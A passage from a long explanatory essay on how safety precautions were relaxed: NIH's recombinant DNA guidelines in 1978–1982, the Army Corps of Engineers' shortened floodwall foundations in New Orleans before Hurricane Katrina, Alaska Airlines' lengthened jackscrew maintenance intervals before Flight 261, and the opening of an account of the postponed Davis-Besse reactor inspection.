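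Interpreting that result requires knowing how infectious the DNA is without any bacteria, which Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) measured in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Even so, a typical infective dose by injection was only a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram, or roughly 20 million to 200 million copies of the viral DNA. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, stayed free of infection. But about 10% of newborn hamsters developed tumours after the DNA was injected into their abdomens.

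The result with living bacteria was reassuring because swallowing bacteria is a plausible laboratory accident, and polyoma was a demanding test. But the team also put the DNA into a virus that infects bacteria, and some of these recombinants infected mice by injection when they carried two copies of polyoma joined end to end. Two critics argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the experiments therefore gave reason for concern. They had a point about what was biologically possible, but injecting purified material is a poor model of an accidental escape, and whole polyoma virus was much more infectious.

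The experiments also tested only one kind of danger, and could not show what would happen if bacteria carried a gene for a toxin or a hormone, or passed their plasmids to a hardier strain in a person's gut. The results appeared in journals in 1979, after NIH had issued its first major relaxation of containment rules.

### The relaxations and the people who approved them

NIH issued the revised guidelines on 22 December 1978. They lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some of the least worrying kinds entirely. They relaxed the rules most for work with K-12. They also included a procedure for further changes, and NIH then revised them about every three months. In September 1979 the advisory committee voted for a broad exemption for *E. coli* work. By August 1982 NIH had exempted many more experiments, lowered containment again and required advance approval for fewer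 experiments. The remaining rules were still compulsory for any institution with NIH funding.

The critics of the 1979 exemption had some evidence. Stuart Levy, a microbiologist, had found that weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than expected. Curtiss, who had developed the strains, told NIH about the finding. Poor survival had been one of the reasons for trusting weakened bacteria, although longer survival does not make a bacterium dangerous.

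NIH was not a neutral judge, because it wanted the research to succeed and paid for much of the containment through its grants. Its director made the final decision. The advisory committee began as 14 scientists, and Singer's 1976 summary of the guidelines lists its chairman as DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. The committee itself asked for two lay members that year, a professor of government and a bioethicist. In 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or occupational health, but scientists could still outvote them. However, NIH had no profits to protect and would have taken much of the blame for a disaster.

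NIH also made its reasoning unusually easy to challenge. Before revising its guidelines in 1978, it mailed its proposals and the reasons for them to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. Outsiders could respond before the change took effect, but they could not block it.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents investigated. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. These outside reviewers reached much the same conclusion as the experts, but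 they were approving the strict rules of 1976, not the later relaxations.

### Wright's criticism and the harmless outcome

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* that the science alone cannot explain the relaxation, because much remained uncertain throughout. In Wright's account, scientists and officials treated narrow findings as grounds for general reassurance, while researchers and a growing biotechnology industry pushed for looser rules and fears of foreign competition added to the pressure. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, the people most exposed to an accident. British policy differed from American policy until about 1978, when worries about competitiveness outweighed the unions' reservations.

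The Falmouth meeting is an example of the stretching Wright means. Its chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that K-12 could not become an *epidemic* pathogen. This left open whether it might make one technician ill, or pass a harmful gene to a tougher bacterium. Yet Talbot, an NIH official writing in 1983, describes a much broader consensus that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not convert it into a pathogen at all. The omission of "epidemic" mattered most to the people working in the laboratory.

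The usual reply is that NIH turned out to be right. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation to a better understanding of the risks, and *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* says the laboratory work had proved generally safe by 1982. By Talbot's count, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones in just over ten years without any demonstrated hazard.

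This is a much better safety record than Apollo's. By the surgeons' rule of thumb, a million clones without an accident would put the risk below about 3 in a million per clone, if the clones were typical and somebody would have noticed the harm. At first it was doubtful that anybody would have noticed, because NIH had no simple way to detect an escaped organism and a cancer could take many years to appear. After decades of further use, a large hidden hazard in ordinary K-12 work seems very unlikely.

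But most of that experience came after the decision. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar's caution by the later absence of harm, and the same rule has to apply to the relaxation he signed. Given what NIH knew in December 1978, easing the rules for K-12 was reasonable, because the worst fear was an epidemic and the evidence against one was strong. The evidence about hormones, toxins and gene transfer to other bacteria was thinner. NIH had funded some research on such risks since 1976, but it did not issue a full plan for studying them until September 1979, nine months after it lowered the precautions.

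## New Orleans: shorter foundations for the canal floodwalls, 1985–2005

Unlike the risks from lunar germs and altered bacteria, the risk of a hurricane flooding New Orleans was not in doubt. In 1985 the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency in charge of the city's hurricane defences, tested a full-size floodwall and concluded that very deep foundations wasted money. It then built walls along the city's drainage canals under a looser rule that allowed shallower foundations. On 29 August 2005 the storm surge from Hurricane Katrina broke through those walls in three places before the water reached the level the Corps had designed them to hold.

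### How an I-wall works

Pumps lift the city's rainwater into three canals that run north to Lake Pontchartrain. A hurricane can push lake water up the canals, so their banks have to keep it out of the neighbourhoods on either side. By the 1980s houses stood close to these earth banks, or levees. This left little room to raise the levees, because an earth levee has to be about six times as wide as it is tall.

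An I-wall can raise a levee without widening it. *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), a history that the Corps commissioned from two outside water policy specialists, describes how I-walls are built. Builders drive sheets of steel into the ground, often through an existing levee, trim the tops level and cap them with concrete. Nothing props the finished wall up from behind. Like a fence post, it relies on the soil around its buried part to hold it upright when water pushes the top towards the houses. Deeper sheets have more soil to brace them, but they cost more.

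The main alternative was a T-wall, which rests on extra piles that stop it tipping. An I-wall costs about a third as much, according to *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee* (Rogers, Kemp and colleagues, 2015), the paper that makes the main case against the Corps.

### The E-99 test

When Congress approved the city's hurricane defences in 1965, the Corps expected them to cost $80 million. By 1982 its estimate had passed $800 million, largely because of inflation and design changes. Federal money for Corps construction had meanwhile stopped growing. In October 1984 the Corps's regional headquarters in Vicksburg, Mississippi, wrote to its New Orleans office that I-walls costing more than $100 million were due over the next few years. Given that expense, the headquarters proposed to find out how deep the sheet piles needed to go.

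There was also a good technical reason. The Corps calculated the foundations' depth with a formula that its engineers thought too cautious, and nobody had checked the formula against a real I-wall under load. Floods had seldom risen high enough against the existing walls to test them.

The formula used a factor of safety, which is the resistance of the soil divided by the resistance needed to keep the wall standing. At 1.0 the wall only just stands. The Corps required 1.5 and assumed a flood lasting weeks, as on a large river. A hurricane surge usually passes within a day, and the calculation gives shorter sheets for such a brief load.

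*E-99 Sheet Pile Wall Field Load Test Report* (Jackson, 1988) is the Corps's own account of the test. In May 1985 a crew drove a wall 200 feet long into soft clay near Morgan City, Louisiana. The old rule required sheets 44 feet deep, but the crew drove these only 23 feet. They enclosed the space behind the wall, began filling it with water in July and raised the level in stages to about 8 feet. Instruments on four of the sheets recorded how far they leaned and the strain in the steel. The water stayed in place until 9 September, when a seal leaked and the enclosure emptied within hours.

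By the old formula, the wall should have fallen over with 8 feet of water against it, because its factor of safety was below 1.0. It stayed up, which was evidence that the formula was too cautious for that site. But the top had moved between 4 and 8 inches, and above 6 feet of water the movement was permanent. Jackson wrote that "failure may have been imminent" as the water reached 8 feet.

The crew had covered the wet side of the wall with plastic and buried its lower edge in the soil to keep water from leaking through the joints between the steel sheets. As the wall leaned away from the water, a gap opened between the steel and the soil on the wet side. Rogers and colleagues say the plastic hid this gap from the engineers. But according to ENR, an engineering trade magazine, the Corps saw the gap and did not connect it with a way the wall could fail. Jackson's conclusions do not mention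 a gap. It is unclear whether anyone saw it, but the Corps did not allow for it in the new rule.

### How the Corps concluded that deeper sheets were a waste

The crew had tested only one depth, so the engineers used a computer program to estimate what deeper sheets would do. They adjusted the soil stiffness in the program until it reproduced the movements they had measured, then ran it again with longer sheets. With 7 feet of water, extending the sheets deeper than 28 feet hardly reduced the wall's movement. Most of the movement seemed to come from soft soil shifting far below, which longer sheets would not prevent. The Corps took this to mean that extra depth would not make the wall more stable.

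This conclusion relied on movement as a measure of safety. Two walls can be calculated to lean by the same amount even though one is much closer to collapse, particularly if the calculation leaves out how they would collapse.

Jackson recommended keeping the calculation for a long flood but lowering its factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.2. The final rule, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sheet Pile Wall Design Criteria* (1989), went further and let engineers skip that calculation for hurricane walls that would not face significant waves, using only the one for a brief surge. It did set a rough minimum depth for the buried part, normally 2.5 to 3 times the depth of the water against the wall. It also stated that engineers could estimate a wall's movement only "with limited accuracy". The New Orleans office had been using a draft of the rule since about the start of 1988, and chose the canals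 as one of the first places to apply it because the potential savings were high.

### Why water in the gap is dangerous

As the water in the canal rises, it pushes the wall towards the houses. The clay on the canal side does not move with it, so a crack opens down the face of the steel and fills with water.

The water then presses on steel that the soil had been covering. Water pressure increases with depth, so the total force on a wall grows with the square of the depth. If 8 feet of water stands against the wall and a gap runs another 8 feet down, the depth doubles and the force quadruples. The net increase is smaller because the soil had also been pressing on the buried steel, though probably not very hard if the clay can stand with a gap beside it. The extra force makes the wall lean further, which can deepen the gap.

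The crack also cuts the levee in two, leaving only the half on the land side to hold the wall up. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Report Details 17th Street Levee's Failure* reports that David Daniel, who led a panel of outside engineers reviewing the official investigation, said this halved the levee's strength. At the 17th Street Canal, the remaining half rested on clay that was strong directly under the levee, where decades of weight had compacted it, but weak under the neighboring back gardens. The water pushed the steel and the soil behind it towards the houses.

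The levee at the London Avenue Canal had sand beneath it, and water that got into the sand could tunnel under the wall. The Corps had known about the sand since 1977, when its engineers warned that high water in the canals could create dangerous upward pressure. The E-99 test wall stood in clay, so the test could not measure this danger.

### What happened in August 2005

At about 6:30 in the morning a section of the 17th Street wall began to move. The water was then 7 to 8 feet above sea level, and the Corps had designed the wall for about 12. By nine o'clock the wall had a gap that eventually grew to 450 feet wide. The London Avenue wall broke in two places at about the same time, with the water more than 4 feet below the design level. Rogers and colleagues write that the 17th Street breach directly and indirectly killed hundreds of people in the Lakeview neighbourhood. They estimate that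 the three breaches caused at least $27 billion in property damage.

The third canal, Orleans Avenue, had similar walls that did not break. This was partly luck, since an unfinished low section let water spill out and kept the level down.

### How much shorter the sheets were, and what they saved

Rogers and colleagues say that the Corps drove the sheets to 17 feet when they should have gone to between 31 and 46, and saved about $100 million. The comparison seems to mix two canals. The 17 feet matches the 17th Street Canal, where ENR's *Sheet Piles Pulled in Big Easy Measure Up, Test Tools Don't* reported that sheets recovered from the breach had reached the specified 17 feet below sea level. The larger figures come from designs for London Avenue. All of them are depths below sea level, so they do not give the length of steel in the ground. Woolley and Shabman list the successive designs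 for the two places where London Avenue broke:

| Design | Rule | Northern breach, feet below sea level | Southern breach, feet below sea level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, local levee board | Old | 31 | 46 |
| 1989, Corps | New | 11.4 | T-wall instead |
| 1990, local levee board, for a smaller storm | Probably old | 24 | 27 |
| 1993, Corps, as built | New | 16 | 16 |

The Corps therefore did make a large cut at London Avenue. At the southern breach, it had first planned a T-wall but settled on an I-wall with short sheet piles.

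The new rule may have changed very little at 17th Street. When the Vicksburg headquarters checked that design in 1990, it found that most of the sheets would go about as deep as the old rule required. If that was true where the wall broke, the old rule would have allowed much the same wall, and the important mistake was ignoring the gap. *Levee Exhibit with Photos*, published by the campaign group Levees.org, applies the figures of 31 and 46 feet to 17th Street, but the record does not support this.

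The saving from shorter sheets is also less certain than it looks. In 1984 the Corps estimated that walls along all three canals would cost $200 million to $250 million, but by 1990 its estimate had fallen to $107 million. Woolley and Shabman infer that all the changes to design and construction together saved perhaps more than $100 million, and shorter sheets account for only part of that.

### Was the saving worth it?

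Rogers and colleagues give figures of $100 million for the saving and $27 billion for the damage. By the inequality for judging a cut, and counting only property, the shorter foundations were worth it only if they raised the chance of such a failure by less than about 1 in 270. Counting the deaths would lower that limit.

The Corps estimated that a storm as severe as the one it designed for would come about once in 300 years. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is about 15%. If only such a storm could break the walls, the saving was worthwhile only if shorter sheets added less than about 1 in 40 to the chance of a failure when it came. A single test wall that stays up cannot establish anything close to that, even if it is a perfect copy of the real ones. (Katrina broke the walls with less water than the design storm would have brought, so the true limit was probably stricter still.)

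Both dollar figures are open to question. If shorter sheets saved only $25 million, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,080. But Woolley and Shabman put the direct flood damage for all of greater New Orleans, where the defences failed in about 50 places, at nearly $28 billion. They also argue that much of the city would have flooded through other breaches even if the canal walls had held. If the three breaches added only half of the $27 billion, the limit rises to about 1 in 135. None of these changes justifies the decision, because the Corps had no evidence that the added risk was below any of these limits.

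The Corps also had little to lose financially, because no court could make it pay for the damage. In 2008 a federal judge, Stanwood Duval, held it responsible for the canal failures but dismissed the case because a 1928 law protects the federal government from such claims.

### Who checked the test

The Corps's Vicksburg headquarters proposed the test, interpreted the results and wrote the new rule. According to Rogers and colleagues, nobody outside the Corps reviewed any of it. The Corps's research station, also in Vicksburg, once had a standing board of outside consultants on soils and foundations who might have questioned the rule, but the government ended the board in 1978 to save money.

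Rogers thinks an outside board might have prevented the flooding, according to *New Orleans' levee system failure after Katrina has mistaken culprit* (2015), a news release from his university, Missouri S&T. That is plausible but hard to know, because the old board advised the research station and might never have seen a test run by the regional headquarters. Its members might also have missed the gap. Tom Jackson, who led the new regional levee authority after the storm, told ENR that designers would not normally have looked for this kind of failure, though he also wondered why nobody had followed up the test. But an outsider could have asked why the Corps was drawing conclusions about many depths from a wall at one depth, even without foreseeing the gap.

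In August 1990 the Corps' chief engineer at Vicksburg objected that the 17th Street sheets were too short for such a critical project and asked for a depth of at least three times the height of the water. The New Orleans office refused, pointing out that it had unusually good surveys and soil samples for that canal. Vicksburg accepted a ratio of 2.5 but asked for deeper sheets along one stretch. By then the local levee board had already hired a contractor to drive the sheets on the east side. Both offices were using the same rule, so neither was likely to question the test behind it.

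The local Orleans Levee Board paid 30% of the cost and represented the people who would be flooded. It had its own engineers and as many as 30 expert advisers, some of them Corps employees. But it was preoccupied with a dispute over two canals. The Corps wanted to put gates at their mouths, which was cheaper, while the board wanted walls so that the city could keep pumping out rain during a storm. Congress sided with the board in 1991. The board had little reason to doubt the foundations, since the Corps had built thousands of miles of levees elsewhere.

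A later warning also came partly from inside the Corps. *Myths of Katrina* (Nelson 2015) cites a 1997 reanalysis of the E-99 results, co-written by an employee of the Corps's research station, which found that floodwalls of this kind would probably fail as the steel moved. Construction of the canal walls ran from 1993 to 1999, so the paper appeared before they were finished.

### How much the engineers knew

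Woolley and Shabman found no sign in the records that anyone at the Corps believed they were trading safety for money. The engineers thought the extra steel did nothing, so they saw no loss of safety in removing it. This account is probably right, but one would expect the same records if a wish to save money had made the engineers too easily satisfied, since people in that position seldom write down that they are taking a risk. The records also contain no study of how shorter sheets would affect the reliability of the whole system, even though choosing walls over gates had exposed many more miles of it to the surge.

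The engineers knew that the test wall differed from the real ones. Most floodwalls in the district stood on top of a levee, but the Corps had put the test wall at the foot of one to save money. Jackson acknowledged this in the report and wrote that the research station would use a computer model to work out what would happen on top of a levee. But the Corps adjusted that model to match the E-99 results, so it could easily leave out whatever the engineers had overlooked in the test.

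Some of the critics have interests of their own. Schleifstein (2015), in *Study*, reports that H. J. Bosworth, an author of the 2015 paper, belonged to Levees.org, and that Rogers and Kemp had been expert witnesses in a lawsuit against the Corps. But Rogers was also correcting a finding from an independent investigation he had helped lead in 2006. That investigation partly blamed the levee board, and he withdrew the finding after reading the board's minutes.

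The official investigation, which the Corps convened, supports the paper on the main physical facts: the 17th Street wall failed before water reached the design level, and a gap helped cause the failure. Its report is milder about the E-99 test, saying that the test was not designed to study how I-walls behave and that some of the movement looked like a warning only "with hindsight." The investigators had at first gone further, claiming that no earlier research could have predicted the failure. Within days a rival team pointed to E-99, which the official investigators had not consulted, and the official investigators dropped the claim from their next report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Sees Design Issue in Failures of Levees*.

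After the storm the Corps replaced the broken I-walls with T-walls. It also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gates at the canal mouths and large pumps to move rainwater past them. In 2007 it prepared to load-test a surviving wall on the London Avenue Canal itself. This time, *Analysis of the London Avenue Canal Load Test* (2007) aimed to predict the wall's behaviour before the test and to decide when the engineers should stop loading it.

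## Alaska Airlines Flight 261: longer intervals between maintenance checks

Unlike the Army Corps of Engineers, which misread a test, Alaska Airlines relied largely on the lack of problems so far when it lengthened the intervals between two maintenance jobs on its MD-80 airliners. On 31 January 2000 one of those aircraft, Flight 261 from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, crashed into the Pacific off California after the threads of a worn nut in its tail gave way, killing all 88 people on board.

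### One screw and one nut

An airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at its tail, keeps the aircraft balanced in level flight. On an MD-80 it is about 40 feet across and sits on top of the tail fin. Hinges hold it at the back, and a single long steel screw, called the jackscrew, holds it at the front. The jackscrew passes through a nut attached to the fin. When a motor turns the screw, the front of the stabiliser moves up or down and the aircraft's nose tilts the other way.

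The nut is made of a bronze softer than the screw, and its designers expected it to wear. Grease slows the wear by keeping the two metals from rubbing directly. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) describes laboratory tests in which samples of the bronze wore about ten times as fast dry as with any of the greases. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the independent federal agency that investigates air crashes.)

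The manufacturer, Douglas, had put two jackscrews in its earlier DC-8. The DC-9, from which the MD-80 descends, had only one, with some spare strength. A tube inside the screw could carry the load if the screw broke, and the nut had two separate spirals of thread in case one failed. But all these back-ups worked only if the nut had some thread left, and Douglas made no provision for losing all of it. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, testified that the agency did not count wear as a type of failure when it certified a design. The agency assumed that maintenance would deal with it.

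On Flight 261 the stabiliser jammed during the climb. More than two hours later, the pilots ran the motor again and the stabiliser broke free. This sent the aircraft into a dive from 31,000 feet to about 24,000. A stop at the bottom of the screw caught against the nut, and the pilots regained some control. About ten minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, and they could not recover.

### The two precautions

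The first precaution was greasing, which required mechanics to pump grease into the nut and brush it along the screw. Boeing, which merged with the manufacturer in 1997, estimated this at 4.5 hours of work.

The other was a wear check, in which a mechanic pulled on the stabiliser with a special tool and measured how far the screw could move inside the nut. This distance is 0.003 to 0.010 inch on a new assembly, and an airline had to replace the assembly if the distance exceeded 0.040 inch. Normal wear adds about 0.001 inch every 1,000 flight hours. Douglas originally thought the nut would last 30,000 hours without checks, but within about a year of the DC-9's entering service, airlines found several nuts wearing six or seven times as fast as that.

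### How the intervals grew

| Schedule | Greasing, flight hours | Wear check, flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's first recommendation | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| Manufacturer's later guidance for the MD-80 | 600–900 | 7,000, or 30 months if sooner |
| Manufacturer, 1996 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Alaska Airlines, 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Alaska Airlines, 1988 | 1,000 | About 6,400 (26 months) |
| Alaska Airlines, 1991 | 1,200 | Unchanged |
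| Alaska Airlines, 1994 | 1,600 | Unchanged |
| Alaska Airlines, 1996 until the crash | About 2,550 (8 months) | About 9,550 (30 months) |
| Legal maximum after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

Alaska Airlines shortened its greasing interval to 500 hours in 1987, but by the time of the crash thirteen years later, the interval was about five times as long.

Several of these changes did not require anyone to think about the jackscrew. From 1988, mechanics greased it at every eighth "A check", a routine inspection. The airline then lengthened the time between A checks from 125 flight hours to 150 and later 200, which also lengthened the time between greasings. Mechanics checked the jackscrew for wear at every second "C check", a much bigger inspection, so those wear checks also became less frequent as the airline lengthened the time between C checks.

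The airline also set some intervals in months, although a nut wears with use. The interval grew by only 15% in months, from 26 to 30, but by about half in flight hours, because Alaska Airlines was also flying its aircraft more. At the 1996 rate of flying, the old 26 months would have meant roughly 8,300 hours. So about 60% of the growth in hours since 1988 came from the busier schedule rather than the change to the rule.

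### What the extensions rested on

The NTSB could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for the longer greasing intervals introduced in 1988, 1991 and 1994. It also found no record of the reasons for the longer wear-check interval in 1988.

In 1996, to justify longer intervals between C checks, the airline reviewed the maintenance histories of five of just over 40 aircraft for faults that mechanics had recorded during those checks. It found that two greasing jobs, on wing doors and elevator hinges, had caused enough trouble to stay on a shorter schedule. The jackscrew had no significant history of trouble, so its wear check moved to the longer interval along with everything else. The FAA approved the change about a month later.

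When the airline extended the greasing interval that same year, it cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. That figure came from an industry working group, which had also lengthened the interval for the whole C-check without analysing each job in it. An FAA official who chaired the group testified that reliability data from the airlines and the manufacturer supported the change. But the group did not consider the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and nobody consulted the manufacturer's design engineers, who did not know the interval had changed.

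### Why a clean record was weak evidence

Five aircraft are a small sample. If 17 aircraft in a fleet of 40 had a hidden fault, a random sample of five would miss all of them about one time in 20. A larger sample would have helped, but not with the main problem, which is that the airline had collected its record under shorter intervals.

When the manufacturer surveyed operators in 1991, MD-80s were being greased every 804 hours on average, and their nuts were wearing at close to the normal rate. This was good evidence for greasing every 800 hours, but much weaker evidence for greasing every 2,550 or 3,600. With frequent greasing, if a mechanic missed a job, a colleague could do it properly a few weeks later, before the nut had worn much. The wear record therefore could not show what would happen if a mechanic missed a job under the longer schedule.

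Before the crash, airlines did not have to keep wear measurements that fell within the limit, so a jackscrew nut at 0.039 inch could look the same on paper as a new one. In September 1997, at the last wear check on the aircraft that crashed, a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch, which was the limit, and the inspector called for a replacement. Three days later, a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the instruction and ordered a new measurement. His colleagues got 0.033 inch five times, and the aircraft went back into service. The lead mechanic later said that nobody should have written up a fault, because the first reading was also within the limit. The inspector's reasoning was better, because he asked how much further the nut could wear before it exceeded the limit, with two years to go until the next check.

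In 1984 the manufacturer told airlines that three jackscrew assemblies had worn out in under 6,000 hours, probably for lack of grease. In 1990 another airline reported a nut wearing at 0.0057 inch per 1,000 hours, more than five times the normal rate. The manufacturer called this case unusual but repeated its advice to grease every 600 hours, in a letter that Alaska Airlines' maintenance department received.

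That case gave reason to doubt the wear-check interval. Aviation engineers usually schedule inspections so that at least two fall before a known type of damage becomes catastrophic, in case somebody misses one. The NTSB assumed that the threads on Flight 261 sheared after about 0.133 inch of wear. A nut that had just passed a check at 0.040 inch and then wore at the 1990 rate would reach that point in about 16,300 hours. To fit in two checks, the interval would have to be under about 8,200 hours. The manufacturer's interval was short enough at 7,200 hours, but Alaska Airlines' was 9,550.

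Longer intervals also produce fewer measurements, which makes it harder to discover that the intervals are too long. Over 30,000 flight hours, an aircraft would have six wear checks at the 1985 interval but only three at the 1996 one. The measurements were also unreliable. After the crash, the NTSB compared repeated checks on the same aircraft and found correlations of only 0.55 and 0.42. Because the wear is so slow, reliable measurements should have agreed closely. Errors could reach 0.030 inch, or three-quarters of the permitted gap.

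### Would shorter intervals have prevented the crash?

Keeping the old wear-check interval would probably have revealed the wear before the crash. Under the 26-month rule, the next check was due in late November 1999, two months before the crash. Under the manufacturer's limit in flight hours, it was due about 1,800 flight hours before the crash. The nut's average wear after September 1997 was about 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, twelve times the normal rate. If it wore steadily, which is uncertain, the gap would have been over 0.1 inch by either date, far too large to miss even with a bad measurement.

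The case against the greasing interval is less clear. The NTSB concluded that grease lasted the full eight months when mechanics applied it properly, because otherwise nuts would have worn out across the whole fleet. Investigators found no working grease on the screw or inside the nut, although the last scheduled greasing was only four months before the crash. The mechanic responsible for that job thought it took about an hour. One bad greasing could not explain how much the nut had worn, so mechanics must have skipped at least one earlier greasing or done it badly.

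A longer interval is dangerous mainly because it leaves less room for such mistakes. Between September 1997 and the crash, the schedule called for three greasings, while 500-hour intervals would have required about 17. If each job had an independent 1-in-10 chance of failing, three failures in a row would happen once in 1,000 times, and 17 in a row practically never. But the failures may not have been independent. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a later account of the accident, points out that dried residue had plugged the passage that carries grease into the nut. Pumping grease at a blocked passage 17 times might have done little more good than doing it three times, unless a mechanic noticed the blockage.

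### Who judged the change

A board of Alaska Airlines' own maintenance, engineering and quality managers made the first assessment. The airline paid for the maintenance, so doing less of it saved money and returned the aircraft to service sooner. An FAA official chaired the working groups of manufacturers and airlines that developed the manufacturer's guidance. Manufacturers know the design best, but they have a reason to want aircraft that are cheap to maintain.

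Each of these assessors could assume that another had done the engineering analysis. The airline relied on the manufacturer's guidance, the working group relied on data from airlines, and the FAA's local inspector accepted what the airline submitted. Nobody seems to have asked how fast a badly greased nut could wear out.

The FAA could have refused the extensions, and it neither paid for the maintenance nor answered to the airline. But it had little independent evidence about the jackscrew and did not ask for any. It also had little ability to notice problems later. The inspector responsible for the airline's maintenance until November 1999 said that after the FAA introduced a new oversight system in 1998, "nobody was out there looking at the carrier."

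The Department of Defense, which checks airlines before using them, did another outside review in September 1998 and found that Alaska Airlines' maintenance management exceeded its standards. After the crash, an FAA team found that staff were not following the airline's procedures and that its quality control was ineffective. The military reviewers were independent, but they were surveying the whole company and had no particular reason to examine the nut that failed. A month after the military review, a senior mechanic told the FAA that people were falsifying maintenance records at the airline's Oakland base. Prosecutors investigated for three years and brought no charges.

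### Was money the motive?

The NTSB's account of the extensions gives no figure for savings and quotes nobody who proposed them to save money. There is evidence of pressure to keep to the flight schedule. The FAA team described heavy use of the MD-80s to keep up a "very aggressive flight schedule". During the September 1997 check, a lead mechanic wrote "PANIC" beside a note about ordering parts and doubted that the aircraft would leave on time. The airline had no replacement jackscrew in stock. None of this proves that anyone passed the nut to keep to the schedule. The lead mechanic explained that the reading was within limits, which was correct under the rules.

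A rough calculation suggests that greasing less often saved very little on its own. In 2000 the airline had 34 MD-80s. At the 1996 rate of flying, greasing every eight months instead of every 500 flight hours saved about six jobs per aircraft each year, or some 940 hours of work across the fleet. That is about half of one mechanic's working year, or $94,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. If each of the 88 lives lost counts as $3 million, also an assumption, the saving was worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of such a crash by less than about 1 in 2,800. The airline had no evidence that the added risk was that small.

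The larger saving was in the C checks, because each one took an aircraft out of service for days. Lengthening the interval from 13 months to 15 eliminated about four C checks a year across 34 aircraft. But the airline could have kept nearly all of that saving and still checked the jackscrew more often by putting it on a separate schedule, as it did with the wing doors and elevator hinges. The mistake was probably due more to carelessness about which tasks were in the maintenance package than to a decision to accept this particular risk to save money.

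### The verdict and the replies

The NTSB found that the probable cause was a loss of control after the nut's threads failed, and that the threads had worn out because the airline had not greased the jackscrew enough. It listed as contributing causes the two longer maintenance intervals, the FAA's approval of them, and the lack of any part that would prevent a catastrophe if the threads failed.

Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* blamed poor greasing combined with the airline's longer wear-check interval, though the airline had relied on the manufacturer's own guidance when it last extended its greasing interval. Alaska Airlines had instead favoured the theory that a new type of grease had corroded the nut. The Seattle Times' *NTSB rejects Alaska theory on crash of Flight 261* (2002) called the investigators' rejection of that theory a setback for the airline and a victory for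 Boeing. In its submission, Alaska Airlines said that "confusing and inconsistent procedures and recommendations" had since changed, and that it had complete confidence in its MD-80s. Board member John Goglia called the crash a maintenance accident in a statement quoted in Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy*.

### What changed

Nine days after the crash, inspectors found metal shavings around the jackscrews of two more Alaska Airlines MD-80s, and both nuts had worn past the limit. On 11 February the FAA ordered all operators of these aircraft to grease the jackscrew every 650 flight hours and check its wear every 2,000. From that summer, operators also had to report their measurements. The FAA threatened to suspend Alaska's authority to do heavy maintenance, but dropped the threat when the airline produced a plan for improvement. By July 2001 the airline had added 341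 maintenance positions.

The NTSB asked the FAA to review every maintenance interval that airlines had extended on important parts without proper engineering evidence. It also wanted airlines to justify any future extension separately for each maintenance job and to get written agreement from the FAA's certification engineers.

The FAA and the NTSB disagreed about whether even a 2,000-hour interval was short enough. Grit in the grease had worn out a nut on a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9 in about 2,500 hours. The FAA replied that a nut worn to twice the limit could still carry the load, and that mechanics would probably see metal particles when they greased it. The NTSB objected that a check might go wrong and that some other cause might wear a nut even faster. It recommended an interval that allowed for both, until the aircraft had a jackscrew that could lose its threads without causing a crash.

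## Davis-Besse: a postponed reactor inspection, 2001–2002

The FAA approved Alaska Airlines' longer intervals without asking for much evidence about the jackscrew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, demanded far more evidence from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 it wanted the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to shut down the reactor by the end of the year and look for cracks in its lid. FirstEnergy's case for waiting did not satisfy the NRC's staff, who drafted an order to shut the plant down. The NRC then agreed to a seven-week delay. The cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted, but acid had also eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid.

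### Why a cracked nozzle is dangerous

The core of a reactor like Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of hot water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The vessel's steel lid is about 6 inches thick and weighs 80 tons. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid to guide the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. The nozzles contain a nickel alloy that can crack after years under stress in hot water.

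A crack running lengthwise along a nozzle lets water seep out, but one running around the nozzle is more dangerous because it can sever the tube. The pressure would then shoot the nozzle out of the lid, and cooling water would pour through the hole. If the emergency pumps failed to replace the water, the core would overheat and melt.

In early 2001 the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, some almost halfway. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Ten of the twelve reactors in this group met the deadline. The NRC gave an eleventh until 19 January because it had been idle for part of the autumn, which left only Davis-Besse.

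### What FirstEnergy stood to save

FirstEnergy wanted to postpone the inspection until 30 March 2002, when it planned to shut the reactor for refuelling. An inspection in December would have meant two shutdowns within a few months. The company raised the expense with NRC, along with a shortage of inspection equipment, the extra radiation its workers would receive and the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio.

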